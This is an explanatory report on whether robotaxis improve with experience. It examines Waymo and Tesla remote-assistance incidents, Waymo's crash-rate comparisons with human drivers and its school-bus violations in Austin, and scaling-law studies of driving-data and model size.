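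Waymo (2026) told the utilities commission in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews had to retrieve the car in the other cases, which numbered at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

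Some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, such as those in ordinary traffic jams. The 96% figure is also easy to misread. California counts a stop of this kind when the car can't proceed without outside assistance, so many of the cars that drove on by themselves may have done so after a remote agent told them it was safe.

City workers also had to help, though a count of Waymo's remote staff would not include them. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another at the substation where the outage began.

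A service can have plenty of staff for an average day and still fail at the peak. Suppose a company has ten agents for one type of request and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 20 requests a minute. Cars normally send 5 a minute, but for half an hour during a power cut they send 25. The queue grows by 5 every minute. After 30 minutes, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an agent. Averaged over the whole day, demand is only a little over a quarter of what the agents can handle.

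On normal days, a large fleet is easier to staff because cars get stuck at different times, which partly evens out the demand for help. In a power cut, many cars get stuck at once, so a larger fleet means a longer queue. Halving the average number of requests per mile would do little to shorten that queue if every car still requested help during the same emergency.

The number of dark traffic signals doesn't explain the backlog. Waymo's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. That averages about 11 a minute over 11 hours, and five or six agents could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer. Requests must have been concentrated in the early evening, answers must have taken much longer than usual, or too few agents had the right certificate. Philip Koopman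 told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

Waymo then changed when its cars request help. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployments, when its fleet was smaller. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there cross dark signals more decisively, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an alert. The change may be sensible, given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed safely. But it will lower requests per mile whether or not the cars have become better at judging intersections, just as a company can lower its disengagement count by raising the threshold at which the software gives up control.

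The episode also fits poorly with the claim that experience reduces the need for help. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles, and the company had used the same confirmation rule successfully in smaller outages. That experience had not revealed what Waymo learned that evening, which concerned staffing and procedures at least as much as driving.

Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if the staff can't keep up. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not say when it would have more capacity for emergencies, according to SFCTA. California's new rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. In August, the utilities commission approved Waymo's plan to expand into more of the state, after the company supplied more detail on how it protects riders during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

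### Tesla: on-board monitors and remote drivers

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in each car. In January 2026, it began running some cars without monitors but kept monitors in others. Tesla reported that a monitor was in the car in all 17 of its robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Publishes Full Robotaxi Crash Narratives, Confirming Remote-Driver Involvement*. Tesla hasn't said how far the cars without monitors drove, so this doesn't show that they were safer.

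Tesla also uses remote driving. Its letter to Markey describes this as a last resort. Staff can first give advice, change the route, reboot the system or nudge the car a short distance. A remote driver can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and cannot exceed 10 miles per hour. The aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Electrek (2026) describes three crashes under remote control:

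- In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward and its monitor asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
- In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour.
- In a Houston case that became public in July 2026, a remote driver was moving a car out of a dead end when it hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour, according to ArenaEV.

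The two Austin cars had no passengers, and no one was injured in Houston. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* acknowledges that most of Tesla's first 17 robotaxi crashes were not the automated system's fault. In the three crashes above, a person was driving badly, but that person had taken over only because the software or the monitor in the car had requested help.

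Three crashes in 22 reports aren't enough to calculate a crash rate for remote driving, because Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive the cars remotely. In the federal database, only the Houston report lists the driver as remote, while the others list a driver in the car or leave the field blank. A search for remote drivers would have missed the two Austin crashes, and until May 2026 Tesla had redacted the descriptions that would have revealed them.

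### When the person is the one learning

In remote driving, the takeover rate can fall because the human driver is improving rather than the software. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) reports on 25 trainees at Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely. The trainees drove 14,292 km on public streets in Las Vegas, in daylight and dry weather, on roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour. A safety driver sat in each car and took over when the trainee made a dangerous mistake, such as drifting out of the lane or braking too late for a sign.

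Trainees' errors led to 183 takeovers by the safety drivers, or about one every 78 km. Takeovers per 100 km fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. The trainees' average speed rose from about 11 to 14 miles per hour, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the drop.

The curve may exaggerate how much each person learned. All 25 trainees contributed to the first 200 km, but only 16 drove beyond 500 km. If the weaker ones dropped out, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. The safety drivers may also have come to trust the trainees they knew. (Hans works for Vay, which has an interest in showing that its training works.)

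Still, a steep fall followed by a plateau would be expected from people learning a new skill, and it looks much like the early part of a curve for improving software. Remote agents could also improve with practice. If a company's agents became quicker, its cars would spend less time waiting and its staff less time helping, even if the software requested help just as often. Hiring many new agents could have the opposite effect. A record of human help therefore has to track the frequency of requests separately from how well agents handle them.

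### Figures that would show a falling need for help

Some of the necessary data already exist. In November 2024, California's utilities commission began requiring robotaxi companies to report cars that get stuck (CPUC, 2024). But Waymo says its quarterly figures are confidential. It first said the same about its figures for the power cut, then voluntarily released the totals. San Francisco's transport agency wants the commission to reject such claims because cities need to know where cars stop and for how long.

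| Figure | What a fall could show | Who has published it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that a person answered, per 1,000 miles | The software handles more situations alone | None of the seven companies |
| Staff time spent helping, per 1,000 miles | Less human work, or quicker staff | None; Cruise gave a share of driving time once, in 2023 |
| Stops of two minutes or more, per 1,000 miles | Cars get stuck less often | Waymo gave a count for one day, without miles |
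| Cars retrieved by hand, per 1,000 miles | Fewer failures that remote advice can't fix | Waymo gave a share of stops for the same day |
| Remote-driving sessions, per 1,000 miles | Fewer cases in which a person must drive | Waymo says it has had none; Tesla gives no count |
| Longest waits for an answer | The service copes better with emergencies | None of the seven companies |

The first figure would be the most useful if a company published it for several years and disclosed any changes to the rules for when a car requests help. The company would also need to separate driving questions from cabin checks, and new cities from old ones. California's new count of immobilized cars should eventually help with the third figure, but it will not include the many requests that remote staff answer before a car gets stuck.

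Waymo could disclose some data despite its worry about competitors. It could set its request rate in one year at 100 and publish later rates relative to that, without revealing the actual rate or how many agents it needs in each city.

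## Waymo's crash and school-bus record as driverless miles grew

Crash rates are another way to judge driverless cars, and Waymo publishes more about its crashes than any other robotaxi company. Its cars' advantage over human drivers in injury crashes barely changed as their total driverless miles grew from 7.1 million by October 2023 to 271.3 million by June 2026. If experience kept making the cars safer, that advantage should have widened.

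### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates its crash rates from the reports it must file with NHTSA, dividing the number of crashes by its driverless miles. On its safety page, it tracks three main types of crash: those in which anyone reported an injury, those in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and those in which someone died or was seriously injured. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

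The human crash rate comes from police reports and government estimates of miles driven. Comparing it directly with Waymo's rate would be misleading, because Waymo reports scrapes that ordinary drivers would not usually report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

Waymo's figure counts crashed Waymo cars, so the right comparison is the number of crashed vehicles among human drivers, not the number of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's figure with the 1.9 would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

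Waymo then makes several adjustments. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) gives most of them for injury crashes in San Francisco, and Waymo's safety page gives the last.

| Human benchmark (surface streets only) | Vehicles in injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Whole country, police-reported | 1.21 |
| San Francisco, police-reported | 3.98 |
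| San Francisco, with unreported crashes added | 5.82 |
| San Francisco, also weighted by where Waymo drives (December 2025) | 7.47 |

Using local data makes the biggest difference, since San Francisco's rate is more than three times the national one. To correct for unreported crashes, Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, based on an estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

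The location weighting accounts for taxis spending much of their time in busy districts. Waymo (2025) divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Introducing this method in October 2024 raised the human benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes.

Without the last two adjustments, Waymo's current 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 66%. Both adjustments seem reasonable, though Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit each city. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

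Waymo also excludes freeway driving from the human data because its driverless cars hardly used freeways until recently. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have made the human benchmark crash rate unfairly low.

### The published results

The table shows how far below the human benchmark Waymo's reported crash rates were in successive releases. The June 2024 figures cover only Phoenix and San Francisco and come from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. The figure at 56.7 million miles comes from Mentat's *One serious crash every eight days*.

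| Data through | Driverless miles | Any injury | Airbag | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 85%, later revised to 80% | – | – |
| June 2024 | 21 million | 73% | 84% | – |
| Early 2025 | 56.7 million | – | – | 85% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

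The early figures are too uncertain to show a trend. Waymo announced the 85% reduction in December 2023, based on three injury crashes, or 0.41 per million miles. In the final version of the paper by Kusano and colleagues, the count is four crashes, or 0.6 per million miles, and the reduction is 80%. One more crash therefore lowered the estimate by five percentage points. With four crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 49% to 95%.

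The 73% reduction reported for June 2024 also used different rules from later figures. The location weighting alone would have raised it to about 79%. But Waymo at the same time widened its definition of an injury crash to include injuries of unknown severity. This and related corrections added six crashes from earlier months to the roughly 17 already counted, which would have lowered the reduction to about 72%.

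The serious-injury figure rose from 92% to 95% because Waymo's cars drove another 100 million miles while the number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three. This is weak evidence of improvement, since even if the true rate had never changed, there would be about a 27% chance of all three crashes falling before 2026. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and some recent reports may not have arrived yet.

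### Crash rates in the newest miles

Self-driving cars can be much safer than human drivers without getting safer with experience. Waymo's cumulative figures are a poor guide to whether its cars are improving, because each release averages the newest driving with everything since 2020. Waymo says it combines the miles because splitting them into smaller groups weakens the statistics, but adds that more mileage makes it possible to look at shorter periods.

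The figures for the first half of 2026 are the June 2026 totals minus the December 2025 totals on Waymo's earlier safety page. The crash counts below are calculated from the published rates and miles, and the human benchmarks for 2026 are calculated from the change in the number of crashes Waymo expects of human drivers.

| City | Injury crashes and miles through 2025 | Rate per million miles | January–June 2026 | Rate per million miles | Human benchmark, before and after |
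|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 34 in 37.9 million | 0.90 | 24 in 29.2 million | 0.82 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 41 in 53.5 million | 0.77 | 14 in 28.9 million | 0.48 | 7.5, 5.3 |
| Phoenix | 40 in 68.6 million | 0.58 | 12 in 23.5 million | 0.51 | 2.0, 1.9 |
| Austin | 7 in 10.7 million | 0.65 | 4 in 10.3 million | 0.39 | 3.3, 3.2 |
| All four | 122 in 170.7 million | 0.71 | 54 in 92.0 million | 0.59 | 3.9, 3.3 |

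Waymo's injury crash rate fell in all four cities, and by 18% overall, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If the true rate in each city had stayed the same, chance would produce a total this low about 8% of the time. The newest count may also rise, because people sometimes report injuries months after a crash.

The human benchmark fell by 16% between the same periods, which is why the reduction stayed at 82%. Nearly all of the benchmark's drop comes from the Bay Area. Waymo may have expanded there into places where people crash less, or the human data may have changed between releases. If the new roads were easier, they could account for most of the improvement in Waymo's own rate.

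The four cities had 48 airbag crashes through 2025 and another 30 in the first half of 2026, which raised the rate from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles. That increase could easily be due to chance, but it's another reason not to read much into the fall in injury crashes.

Expansion to new cities explains little of why Waymo's injury crash rate stayed flat. Atlanta, which Waymo added to the comparison in 2026, had seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, and including it raises the cumulative rate by less than 1%. Growth in Los Angeles matters more, because Waymo's injury crash rate there is the highest of the four cities, and the city's share of their combined miles rose from 22% to 32%. If each city's crash rate had stayed the same, this shift and smaller changes in the other cities' shares would have raised the overall rate from 0.71 to about 0.75.

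Freeway driving can't directly explain the flat trend, because the safety comparison still covers only surface streets. Waymo began opening freeways to riders in three metropolitan areas in November 2025, according to a company post quoted by TipRanks, but the published reductions don't show how safe the cars are at freeway speeds.

NHTSA's looser reporting rules of June 2025 don't explain it either, because companies can leave out some minor property damage but must still report crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

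### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, used a different method to deal with unreported crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 977 crashes that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real collision. They then read the written account of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

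159 of the 736 usable crashes met this test or might have. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of them over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes.

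The San Francisco result may understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo warns in its release notes that California's police data systematically miss crashes with only property damage, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues also used the whole urban area, including suburbs, and didn't correct for unreported crashes. They put the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Even against that lower figure, Waymo's cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes.

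The study is a useful outside check, though it isn't fully independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons. Still, they counted every doubtful case against Waymo and reached a conclusion similar to the company's.

The study also gives crash rates by year, unlike Waymo's headline figures. Waymo's rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. The rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, the two cities where Waymo drove most. Injury crashes fell more steeply, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles, but there were only 14 of them, and another seven crashes had no record of how badly people were hurt.

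Together with the figures for early 2026, this suggests that Waymo's cars have probably become somewhat safer per mile, but neither comparison is conclusive or isolates the effect of driving experience. Teoh and colleagues conclude more modestly that Waymo is "maintaining a level of safety" as it expands. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo similarly praising the "consistency of safety performance" in its results.

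A broader measure shows no clear trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided publicly recorded self-driving incidents by all companies' test miles in California from late 2020 to 2024. The rate fell slightly, but the decline was not statistically significant. The measure is crude because it counts incidents from several places but miles only from California.

### Why better driving may barely lower the crash rate

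Other people seem to be largely responsible for most of Waymo's remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to five of its 64 driverless crashes, and possibly to five more. Preventing all ten would have lowered Waymo's crash rate by only 16%.

The types of crash fit this explanation. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human benchmark rate. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and in most of them the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. In the IIHS study, the Waymo hit the other vehicle from behind in only two of 15 rear-end crashes between two vehicles.

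Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across driverless cars from all companies. Most companies don't publish their mileage, so Jang used a language model to classify the written crash reports and compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often in such crashes.

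A careful driver can avoid some crashes that others would cause, for example by braking earlier and more gently, but a car waiting at a red light can do little about a distracted driver behind it. As Waymo's software makes fewer mistakes, further learning has less effect on the total crash rate, so the rate could stay flat even while the software is still improving. Waymo could test this by publishing a separate rate for crashes its cars caused, but it declines to assign fault, which it regards as a legal question.

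### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. CleanTechnica suggests that Waymo's numbers might look less impressive next to new cars with modern safety features. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads. It also points to a study it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the gap. Nobody has reliable mileage for sober, attentive drivers, so how Waymo compares with them is still unknown.

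Empty cars are a more serious problem for comparisons with human drivers, because a robotaxi on its way to pick up a rider has nobody inside to get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved empty cars. Among the more serious crashes that Jang studied, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied. Jang concludes that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

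Jang's figure describes what happens once a crash has occurred, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in proportion to the difference between 28% and 44%, its 82% reduction would become about 72%. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes are also down 82%, which empty cars could hardly explain.

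Deaths are so rare that Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles yet to compare them separately. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that RAND's calculation requires even if nobody dies.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Yarin and Anand (2026), two former safety managers at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a clear example.

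### School buses in Austin

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, nearby drivers generally have to stop so that children can cross the road. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

Cameras on school buses in Austin showed that this fault recurred. The school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. The cars were in seven injury crashes in all their driverless miles in the city through the end of 2025. The crash comparison includes none of the violations.

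Waymo tried to fix the fault that autumn. The district complained that five of the 19 violations happened in November, after Waymo reported a software fix. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars, which for a fault like this means a software update. According to the recall, all the cars had the corrected software by 17 November. But the bus cameras recorded more violations after that date, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, opened its own inquiry.

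The school-bus violations are a good test of learning from experience because Waymo knew about the fault, had recordings of it and could update every car at once. The 19 violations averaged about 1.4 a week. At that rate, the chance of three school weeks passing without one was less than 2%, so a complete fix should soon have been obvious.

The later violations show that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have helped. A drop from 1.4 violations a week to one a month would be a large improvement. Measuring any improvement would require Waymo to publish how many stopped buses its cars met and how often the cars stopped correctly. The number of violations also depends on how many cars Waymo runs in the city and how many buses carry cameras.

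Stopped school buses aren't rare for a fleet the size of Waymo's, which had driven 127 million driverless miles by the end of September 2025. But these encounters vary. The bus may be across several lanes, another vehicle may hide its stop sign, or the lights may change just as the car arrives. A fleet can encounter many buses but few with the combination of details that its software gets wrong.

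More driving also helps only if someone notices the car's mistakes. When a car misreads a school bus's signals and drives past without incident, its records may look like an ordinary trip's. Waymo's Critic program searches driverless trips for poor driving, but it could miss an error if it classifies it as acceptable driving. In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras that Waymo didn't own.

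Better recognition software wouldn't have prevented every violation either. In the case mentioned earlier, the car passed the bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. To prevent that, Waymo would have to change how its remote assistants answer, or stop the car from acting on such an answer when children may be crossing.

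## Experiments that vary the amount of driving data

Waymo's crash and takeover records cover years in which its cars, roads and software all changed along with its mileage. Training experiments can keep most of the other factors constant. Researchers train a driving network on a small set of recordings, then on a larger set, and give both versions the same test. If the second version does better, the extra data is the likely cause. These experiments are therefore the most direct evidence on whether experience improves driving software, although they mostly test the software on recordings or in simulators.

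These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of data, because training on a larger dataset usually takes more computation. For example, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained on 10,000 to 4 million short driving examples. Training on the largest set took about 50 times as many steps as training on the smallest.

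### How slowly a power law improves

Most of these studies fit their results with the same kind of power law as the experience curve, with training data in place of cumulative miles:

error = a × (amount of data)^(−α)

If the exponent α is 0.1, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a 21% cut. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10, or about 1,000 times the data. With an exponent of 0.2, halving it would take 32 times the data.

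Many fits also include a constant that sets a floor below which the error never falls. The floor may exist because nobody can fully predict what other drivers will do, or because the network is too small to make full use of the data. Near the floor, more data reduces the error very little, whatever the exponent.

Power laws also appear in related tasks. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits them to networks that generate driving video. These networks don't drive, but better generated video could improve simulators.

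### Predicting what a driver did next

In an open-loop test, researchers give the network a recorded scene and compare the path it predicts with the path the human driver took, without using the prediction to control the car.

Huang, Wolff and colleagues ran a large test of this kind at Cruise (*DriveGPT*, 2025). They trained networks with 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on up to 120 million segments of human driving. They mainly measured loss, which is high when a network assigns a low probability to what the driver actually did. As the data grew, loss fell with an exponent of 0.102, almost the same as in the example above, and the fit held for every network size except the smallest. They estimated that cutting the best loss by another 10% would take 350 million more examples, and a 20% cut about 1.4 billion more.

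They also varied the amount of data while keeping the network at 26 million parameters, which comes closer to isolating the effect of data. The table gives each result as a percentage of the result with the smallest dataset.

| Training examples | Path error | Planned paths that leave the road | Planned paths that hit another road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 million | 56% | 33% | 27% |
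| 85 million | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| 120 million | 49% | 20% | 20% |

Over this range, the fitted curve implies that loss fell by about a third, while planned collisions fell by 80%. A small exponent for loss can therefore accompany a large drop in planned collisions, which matter more. But most of that drop came early. Increasing the data nearly sixfold, from 21 million to 120 million examples, cut planned collisions by only another 27%.

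*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) tested networks that turn camera images directly into a path. The training datasets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, each twice the size of the one before, and the test recordings came from different places than the training data. The last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the network's average error in predicting where the car would be in three seconds by 2.6%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres.

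Naumann and colleagues then estimated how much more driving further gains would take:

| Further cut in error | Extra hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

The amount of data needed rises so steeply because the network's error was already close to the lowest the fitted curve predicts. According to that curve, no amount of data would cut the error by more than about 7%. The estimates of how much data is needed may even be too low, because when the researchers used their smaller datasets to predict how much data the 8,192-hour result would need, they got only 4,793 hours.

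But the floor also depended on the network. A version with a larger image-processing part reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours. A company whose progress slowed could easily conclude that it had run out of useful data when it actually needed a larger model.

### Balancing data against model size at Waymo

Waymo's study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, far more than NVIDIA's. Its networks received a simplified description of the scene rather than camera images. The description contained the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users. Each network used five seconds of this history to predict the movements of eight road users at once, including the Waymo car, over the next 11 seconds.

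The team trained 84 networks on seven computing budgets. Within a fixed budget, a larger network has to make do with fewer training examples, so there is a best compromise between the two. The best network size grew as computation^0.63 and the best number of examples as computation^0.44. With ten times the computation, a developer should use a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. (These exponents describe how to divide a budget, not how fast the error falls.)

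With the same amount of training compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a lot of driving data is needed to cover the less common manoeuvres.

Loss fell as a power law in computation, but the curve began to flatten at the largest amounts. The loss may have been approaching the limit of what anyone can predict about traffic, but the team couldn't rule out the limited dataset, overlapping training examples or the simplified description of the scene as causes.

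Using more computation after training also improved predictions. When the researchers had a small network generate more possible futures for each scene, it could match a larger one, up to a point. A car could therefore get better at prediction with a faster computer and no new data.

### Letting the network drive in simulation

In a closed-loop test, the network's decisions move a simulated car, so its mistakes can build up. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the network receives a view that rarely appears in recordings of competent drivers, and its next decision may be worse. An open-loop test doesn't show this build-up because it returns the car to the human's path after each decision.

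Naumann and colleagues tested NVIDIA's networks in a simulator on two highway routes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. They measured the average distance before the car left the drivable area, the closest measure in these studies to miles per disengagement. The distance increased with up to 256 hours of training data, then stalled at around 1 km, even though the networks' predictions improved with the full 8,192 hours. Making the training images look more like the simulator's didn't help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

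Zheng and colleagues found something similar with about 30,000 hours of driving. Their open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188, but their closed-loop scores did not. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 examples, and the score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. The closed-loop test had only 100 scenarios, so some of the unevenness could be noise.

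Waymo's networks did keep improving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues gave each one a route and let it drive for 30 seconds among simulated road users, some of which could react to it. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell along a curve similar to the one for loss, again with a floor. The researchers cautioned that the range of computation they tested was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

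The difference probably arose because NVIDIA's network had to steer from a single simulated camera view with no memory of previous moments, while Waymo's received an accurate description of the scene and its recent history. Waymo also enlarged its networks along with the data, which makes its result more encouraging for developers but less useful for isolating the effect of experience. When computation increases 100-fold, roughly the range of the study, the best network size grows 18-fold and the best dataset size only about 8-fold. Some of the improvement in simulated driving must have come from the larger networks, and the study doesn't show how much.

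Waymo's blog post about the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, concludes that "real-world AV performance can be improved by increasing training data and compute". That may well be true, but the study tested it only in simulation.

### Whose driving counts as experience

Waymo's researchers used only miles that safety drivers drove by hand, deliberately leaving out any that the software had driven, fully or partly. The networks in DriveGPT and the NVIDIA study also learned by imitating human drivers. So these experiments show that a network improves with more examples of human driving, not that a car improves by driving more itself.

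Some useful training examples come from other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on the road users around a Waymo car, then tested how well they predicted the Waymo car's path. The networks did reasonably well and improved with scale in much the same way as those trained with the Waymo car's path. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles that included the Waymo driver's own path. Waymo's sensors recorded all of the observations, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

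A total of self-driven miles, even one as large as Tesla's, leaves out all of this driving. A car can record dozens of other drivers in one mile of heavy traffic and none on an empty highway.

### Why rare failures outlast a falling average

Suppose a network's predictions are off by 1 metre in ordinary situations and by 5 metres in dangerous ones, which make up one situation in 10,000. The dangerous situations add only half a millimetre to the average error. If more data cuts the ordinary error by 10%, the average also falls by almost 10%, even if the error in dangerous situations doesn't change. If engineers eliminated the dangerous errors, the average would fall by only 0.05%, and they might not notice. In the NVIDIA data, 92% of the driving was just keeping to a lane.

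Learning from recordings of competent drivers has another problem. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that nearly all recorded interactions ended safely. A network trained on them to predict what happens next sees many dangerous situations in which somebody braked in time and hardly any in which nobody did, so it may learn that such situations usually end safely. More hours of the same kind of driving would not correct this.

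Adding examples of manoeuvres that a network handles badly can greatly reduce its error on them. Zheng and colleagues did this for two manoeuvres while keeping the whole dataset at 2 million examples. When they increased the examples of merging from a side road onto a main road from 643 to 2,569, the error fell by 23%. When they increased the examples of a type of lane change near side roads from 4,972 to 21,836, the error fell by 33%. If these manoeuvres had followed the overall power law, the same gains would have required enlarging the whole dataset by about 6 million and 15 million examples, respectively. Both results are open-loop, so they may not carry over fully to driving.

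In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided driving data into groups and fitted a separate scaling law to predict how adding data from each group would affect several measures of good driving. They then repeatedly added data from the group with the largest predicted gain. Their method outperformed other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less data.

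A large, varied set of ordinary driving data can still help a network handle some unusual situations missing from its training. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of scene from the training data, then tested the networks on them. One type involved steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 training examples, the network did clearly worse on these scenes than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the difference had disappeared, apparently because the network had learned highway driving and obstacle avoidance separately and could combine them.

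### Training on failures instead of adding hours

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, compared adding more ordinary data with practising on failures. As they increased the training data from 12,000 to 103,000 recorded scenes, performance in rare, dangerous situations improved more and more slowly. They then took the network trained on 50,000 scenes and found recordings where its planned path led to a collision or off the road. They rebuilt these scenes in a simulator, varied the behaviour of the other traffic, and let the network practise by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. This network did better than one trained on more than twice as many ordinary scenes. By extrapolation, matching it with ordinary data alone would take 10 to 14 times as much, though that estimate goes far beyond the data they had.

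The next table shows how the same network performed after different kinds of extra training. Success means getting through a dangerous four-second scene without colliding or leaving the road. The progress score reflects how far the car got along its route.

| Extra training | Success | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
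| Simulated replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive practice on rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive practice with varied traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

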